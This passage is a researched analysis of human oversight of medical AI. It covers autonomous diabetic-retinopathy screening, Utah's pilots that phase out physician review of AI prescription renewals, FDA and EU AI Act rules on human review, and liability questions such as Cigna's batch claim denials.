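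| Diseased but missed | 31 | 25 |
| Healthy or mild, referred needlessly | 70 | 75 |
| Healthy or mild, told to return in a year | 688 | 731 |

At the trial's rate, about 1 in 23 people with a negative result has the disease. Most of them are not in immediate danger. The AI missed 25 participants with the disease, but only one of them was among the 38 whose photographs showed a sight-threatening form. The other 24 had less severe disease. Screening people again after a year could detect cases the AI missed, since there will probably be more damage to detect.

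The trial had no group in which a clinician reviewed the AI's results, so it can't show whether review would have improved them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of the disease, measured by the same grading standard. The comparison is rough because those studies had different patients, but it gives little reason to think that a specialist checking the AI's results would have caught most of the disease it missed.

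### The people who remain

The operator who takes the photographs still affects the result. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues think the drop to 87 percent was partly due to poorer photographs from newly trained staff.

The specialist sees about 281 of every 1,000 patients instead of all of them. She examines each one before treating anything, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit rather than an unnecessary treatment.

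According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the software's errors by contract, an arrangement the article calls exceptional. This is sensible, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't check the result. It also gives the company a financial reason to keep the software accurate. But a patient can only claim for a missed diagnosis if she finds out about it. If she loses some vision three years after the screening, it may be impossible to tell whether the AI missed the disease or the disease developed afterwards.

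### Auditing the negative results

Someone therefore has to check how the software performs after a clinic installs it. The specialist's findings are not enough, because she sees only the patients the software flags and so never sees the cases it misses.

If the AI's sensitivity fell from 87 to 75 percent, perhaps because of a new camera, referrals among 1,000 patients with the trial's rate of disease would drop from about 281 to 252. The specialist would confirm 72 percent of those referrals instead of 75 percent. She would probably notice neither change, although the number of missed patients would almost double, from 31 to about 60. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the paper on eye-disease software, makes the more general point that removing the clinician lets a clinic screen more people but ends the steady supply of feedback.

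As with chest X-rays left to an AI, the remedy is to have experts examine a random sample of the negative cases. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 4 missed cases before the fall and 8 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 500, they would expect about 22 and 40, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

The experts would also need better images than the AI had. If they only reread the AI's photographs, they would miss disease outside the frame, and the audit would make the AI look more accurate than it is. This may be another reason the laboratory result was as high as 97 percent, since the experts there had graded the same photographs as the AI.

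A cheaper check is to run the software on images that people have already graded. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) did this with a competing program in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, using images from 101,710 visits to 404 clinics. People had also graded the cases the program called negative, so the comparison could reveal missed disease. Several of the researchers worked for the program's maker. The method also depends on people continuing to grade images, and they stop once the software replaces them.

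### Why this task suited autonomy

The software is used to answer one question about one disease, and experts have an established scale for grading the answer. Retinopathy also usually develops slowly enough to allow another test in a year, whereas a patient whose condition was missing from the Leeds program's list might need surgery that night.

The AI can still clear patients who show signs of eye diseases it does not test for. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the AI cleared six of them. It also cleared 13 of the 26 with deposits or thinning that can indicate another disease of the retina. A patient who hears "negative" may think her eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

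In eye screening, patients with uncertain or positive results can be referred for further examination. Ten of the 33 people whose images the AI could not use had retinopathy, so clinics should refer such patients too. Proposals to let AI clear mammograms alone are harder to accept, partly because a missed breast cancer may become much more dangerous before the next screening.

The most important reason may be that so many patients would otherwise go unscreened. This makes the second test of oversight easy to pass, because eye specialists working without AI can't detect disease in patients they never see.

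### Do more patients get screened and treated?

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomized ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100 percent. A rate this high is possible because the clinic can take the photographs during a visit the patient is already making. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that LumineticsCore gives its result on the spot, without a specialist or remote reading service.

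But screening saves patients' sight only if those who test positive see a specialist. Suppose half of all referred patients keep their appointments, which is slightly generous given the national figures. If a family doctor refers all 1,000 patients without AI screening, and the specialist never misses the disease, she will find it in 121 of the 242 who have it. The AI will identify 211 of the 242, but if half of those keep their appointments, the specialist will see about 105, fewer than if everyone had been referred.

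Screening with the AI works better than referring every patient to a specialist if more than 57 percent of the patients it correctly refers keep their appointments. That seems achievable, since a person with a positive result has a stronger reason to go than a person due for a routine check. Specialists also miss some disease, which lowers the percentage needed. AI screening also requires 281 appointments instead of 1,000, so patients may be seen sooner.

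### Newer systems

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, and the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. Developers have since tried to make the equipment cheaper and easier to use. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of LumineticsGo, which needs only one image per eye from a handheld camera that costs less but captures less of the retina. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three studies of another program, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Many of these researchers, too, worked for the program's maker.

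All these systems look for the same disease. A pilot in Utah goes further, because its AI will both diagnose acne and prescribe for it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health, which can then issue a first prescription. The AI may choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). As with retinopathy, the task is narrow and most errors should be reversible.

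### Utah removes the reviewer in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product. Its first medical pilot, which began in January 2026, lets a chatbot from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

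Physicians withdraw from the renewal process in three phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, sets out the original terms. In the first phase, a physician is in the loop and reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the drug. In the third, physicians only audit a sample. The state later tightened the first step, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own before it can advance, so a good record with allergy pills no longer counts toward blood thinners.

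The acne pilot works in a similar way. So does a second renewal pilot, in which the company Legion Health handles psychiatric drugs under terms published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Review of a sample | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% a month | Benchmarks, without figures in the original terms |
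| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95%, and no serious harm |

The figures for Nolla are the company's, as ABC News reported them. ASCO AI in Oncology gives different intervals for the later reviews.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share of recommendations approved by at least one physician to 97 percent. This second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded cases the first physician had approved. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of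 requests to physicians, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious.

Agreement is also a weaker standard than the one the eye software had to meet. The readers in Wisconsin graded better images than the software received, and they did not know its answer. Doctronic's own physicians review interactions the AI has conducted, so they may defer to its recommendation or miss a side effect it didn't ask about. A physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI every time. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if its physicians questioned some patients themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation.

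Even honest agreement in 250 cases proves little about rare harm, because the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be about 1.2 percent if none of the 250 is dangerous. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does so between phases, the earlier reviews will apply to a version that patients no longer use. IDx-DR, by contrast, stayed locked throughout its trial.

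Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has read it. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover the claims itself.

About three months after the launch, the state wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked it to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, since patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response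 to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. Physicians were still doing so in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state's answer to the board will no longer apply once physicians stop reviewing every decision.

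## Law: the human reviewer as a legal requirement

Utah's officials defended the Doctronic pilot by saying that a physician reviewed every decision. Since the 1980s, American regulators have also treated medical software as safer when a professional can intervene. The European Union now legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI. These rules work only if the reviewer has the time and ability to catch mistakes.

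### From the 1987 draft to the Cures Act

In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on which computer products it would regulate as medical devices. In a 1989 draft that repeated the main points, the agency said it would not actively oversee stand-alone software intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". MYCIN would probably have fallen into this category, since a physician would have read its advice before prescribing anything.

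The FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) set out the agency's second thoughts about its policy. Some manufacturers had sold accessories for regulated devices without submitting them for review, probably because they misunderstood the policy. More fundamentally, software had become so complex that the FDA found it hard to decide when practitioners understood it well enough to notice a significant error. Bainbridge had raised much the same objection about process plants.

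In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, under which software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, rather than rely primarily on the software.

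A developer whose software meets these conditions does not need the FDA's permission to sell it, which saves considerable time and money. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that this rewards developers for keeping a human in the loop, and that this person then does some of the checking a regulator would otherwise do. They also note that the law depends on what the designer intends, so nobody has to show that clinicians actually review anything. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a program that warns of sepsis, the team worked with regulators to make sure it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

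Because of the condition about images and signals, most of the programs tested on mammograms, chest X-rays, heart sounds and colonoscopy videos count as devices even if a specialist reviews every result. The exemption matters most for software that works from text and numbers, such as language models that suggest diagnoses from a patient's record.

### The 2022 guidance and its revision

The FDA's guidance on how it applies the four conditions is not legally binding. The 2022 version was fairly strict. According to *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024), exempt software could not be for urgent decisions, because people tend to rely on software when time is short. It could not give only one recommendation, because people would tend to defer to it, and it had to supply a lot of information to support its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision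 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought some of these limits had no basis in the law and held back useful software.

The FDA replaced this guidance in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes this large. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

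The main change in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still treats such software as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

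The National Law Review observes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge that only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap because the judgment that the alternatives are improbable may come from the program itself. A physician most needs a list of alternatives when the program gives a wrong diagnosis high confidence, but in that case she won't see the correct diagnosis on the screen.

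Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the FDA still considers urgency when it asks whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information.

The table applies the current test to two of the FDA's own examples.

| Condition for exemption | List of treatment options for kidney failure | Alarm for sepsis |
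|---|---|---|
| Does not analyze images or signals | Met | Met |
| Uses ordinary medical information | Met: diagnosis, test results, age and similar details | Met: information about the patient |
| Supports a professional's judgment | Met: offers several options | Not met: gives a specific diagnosis or instruction |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Met: there is time, and the software names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them and reports missing data | Not met: the decision is too urgent |
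| Result | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

This distinction makes sense because a doctor planning treatment for kidney failure can look up the guideline, while a doctor responding to a sepsis alarm may have to act at once.

Another pair of examples shows a weakness in the test. Two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank drugs by how patients fared in past studies. The cancer program is exempt because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its developer could apparently escape regulation by adding the missing material, even if no physician opened it.

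The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not ask the makers of exempt software to show that physicians reject bad recommendations. Price objects that the exemption assumes professionals have the time, training and inclination to evaluate the advice, when they may instead take the first option listed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

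The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to make human oversight possible, whereas the FDA's test uses human review to decide which software is exempt from regulation. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the EU requirement.

The article's first paragraph requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second requires this oversight to aim at preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires the amount of oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy and the setting. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both.

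The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The medical examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the law.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and detect faults and unexpected results | A doctor knows that a heart-sound program learned only from young people, and notices if it starts to fail |
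| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A radiologist remembers that a mammogram without marks may still show cancer |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A radiologist knows whether a score of 30 percent is high or low for the X-ray in front of her |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A clinician rejects an AI's objection to her treatment plan |
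| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A supervisor halts an AI's conversation with a patient |

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. The article has no such rule for medical diagnosis.

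A developer can satisfy clauses (d) and (e) largely by adding buttons, but noticing a fault depends on the person. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could reject any of the AI's answers, yet most did not notice that it was failing. Article 14 requires developers to "enable" people to notice such failures, but does not specify how to measure whether they do.

Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft of the act for mentioning automation bias without explaining how to counter it, and the final text doesn't explain it either. Kunar and Watson's results with mammogram software suggest that a mild warning would not be enough. Crootof and colleagues also complained that the draft mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. The final act improves on this in Article 26, which requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to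 people who have all three.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The high-risk rules were originally due to cover AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date as August 2, 2028. The amendments that delayed the rules were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament says the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

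The article may never fully apply to these devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of medical-device law under which the AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, an industry association that had recommended the 2028 date, describes work on the revision as ongoing.

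### What is the human for?

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a human to an AI system without saying what the human is supposed to do. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the software, such as poor handling of unusual cases, and add a person because people handle such cases well. They expect the combination to have the strengths of both, but working with software changes what people do, and the result may combine human slowness with the software's inflexibility.

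Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people the decision affects, or bear responsibility for it. The person might also stand in as proof that someone has considered the case, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people use the system.

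These jobs can conflict, since someone whose job is to slow decisions down makes the system less efficient on purpose. Price adds that patients may want a doctor who puts the patient's interests first, while a hospital wants better results on average, and that doctors may want to stay in charge partly to protect their jobs and prestige.

The two tests of oversight mainly measure whether the reviewer corrects errors, so a doctor who fails both may still be worth having if the law requires her for one of the other jobs.

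### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna's handling of claims shows how little a legally useful review may involve. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the tests and procedures on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match under Cigna's rules, the software passed the claim to one of the company's doctors for denial. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

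That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A doctor signed each denial, so a human was formally in the loop, but nobody can consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds. The doctors were doing what Crootof and colleagues describe as standing in.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. This is a fair distinction, though a patient could still be left with the bill. The doctors' speed would do no harm if the matching rules were always right, but then their signatures would add nothing. If the rules were sometimes wrong, the doctors were signing too quickly to find out.

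California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars an insurer's AI or other software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers insurers' reviews both before and after treatment.

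The law requires more than a signature but sets no minimum review time, so a hurried doctor could still claim to have considered everything. To enforce the requirement, regulators would need to know how long doctors spend on each case. Independent doctors would also have to review a sample of the denials because, as in Utah's pilots, frequent agreement with the software would not show that the doctors had read the files.

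A similar problem arises under European data protection law, which restricts important decisions made "solely" by automated means and so gives companies a reason to add a person. Official guidance, which Crootof and colleagues quote, therefore requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a person routinely applies the computer's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as fully automated. By that standard, a doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the files would probably not count as a human in the loop.

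### Liability for following or rejecting advice

In an American malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the physician was less careful than a competent colleague would have been, and that this caused harm. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, whether or not AI was involved. But a physician who follows wrong advice from AI can't simply blame the software, because she had the final say. Crootof and colleagues think she is more likely to be held liable than the developer, although the law is still unsettled. The maker of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability for its software's errors.

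She can also face liability for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump is cancer.

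The two risks are not equal. Suppose an AI flags 100 lumps that specialists consider harmless, and 5 of them are cancers. If the specialists always defer to the AI, 95 patients have biopsies they did not need. If they always overrule it, 5 patients get a late diagnosis, and each has a medical record showing that the AI flagged the lump. A specialist is probably more likely to be sued over one of those 5 delays than over one of the 95 biopsies, which many colleagues would regard as merely cautious. She therefore has a personal reason to defer even when she thinks the AI is wrong. A legal right to override the AI, like the one in Article 14, does not remove that pressure.

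Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of a 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this turned off some safeguards. Steering control then moved between stations without the crew realizing, partly because the on-screen notice was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the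 system is known to have faced any consequences.

A physician who reviews AI output may be in a similar position. She usually does not choose the software, set the threshold at which it flags a patient, or decide how many cases she must review in an hour. Crootof and colleagues warn that if the law blames whoever made the final decision, developers benefit from having a human in the loop, even one who can't affect the result. Still, the idea does not excuse every reviewer. A doctor who signs denials without opening the files may be under pressure from her employer, but she knows she has not read them.

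### Moving the duty to hospitals and developers

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more broadly, in a June 2026 *Lancet* article summarized in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), that human oversight in health care works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection. Clinicians lack the time to question the AI, and a single reviewer may be unable to see some kinds of harm. For example, if an AI misses a disease more often in older women from one ethnic minority, a physician who sees three such patients a year will probably never notice. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, rules that assume a person is always available are unrealistic and may increase the risk.

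Human review is more than symbolic in some settings. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists dismissed most of the software's false alarms, which spared many healthy women further tests. The American exemption also has a practical justification, since without it the makers of simple programs, such as one that warns of dangerous drug combinations, might need FDA approval. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues that AI that assists people gives better results than either people or AI alone. That is a reasonable goal, but a law can't achieve it just by requiring a person to be present.

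Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes. Clinicians would treat the AI's output as one opinion among several when they discuss a patient, community bodies could suspend harmful systems, and more of the liability would move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy AI. The first change still depends on clinicians having time for a discussion. The power to suspend systems is more promising, provided that the community bodies see results for many patients.

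*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, also proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. It argues that injured patients are less likely to be compensated because contracts can limit an AI company's liability and existing law often makes it hard to trace a harm to its source.

Shifting liability to hospitals and developers would give them a reason to find out whether reviewers catch errors and to allow reviewers enough time to do so. But a hospital that had to pay for every mistake might order its physicians to always follow the AI, and a physician with no liability would have less reason to check. Sharing liability would avoid both extremes. Physicians would remain responsible for careless decisions, hospitals for workload and monitoring, and developers for software faults.

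Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate the human and the machine as one system instead of just adding a person. Price told Michigan Law that hospitals need to monitor how well the human and the AI perform together over time. Such monitoring would be expensive, and wealthy institutions such as Harvard can afford to design good systems while many others can't. He therefore wants policymakers, academic medical centers and nongovernmental organizations to develop shared standards.

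In his 2024 comment, Price also suggests that some AI systems should work safely almost regardless of who the human in the loop is or how much training they have. The FDA's exemption, by contrast, is based on the assumption that an expert will judge the advice. A developer who followed Price's suggestion would have to provide evidence that the software is accurate enough without an expert.
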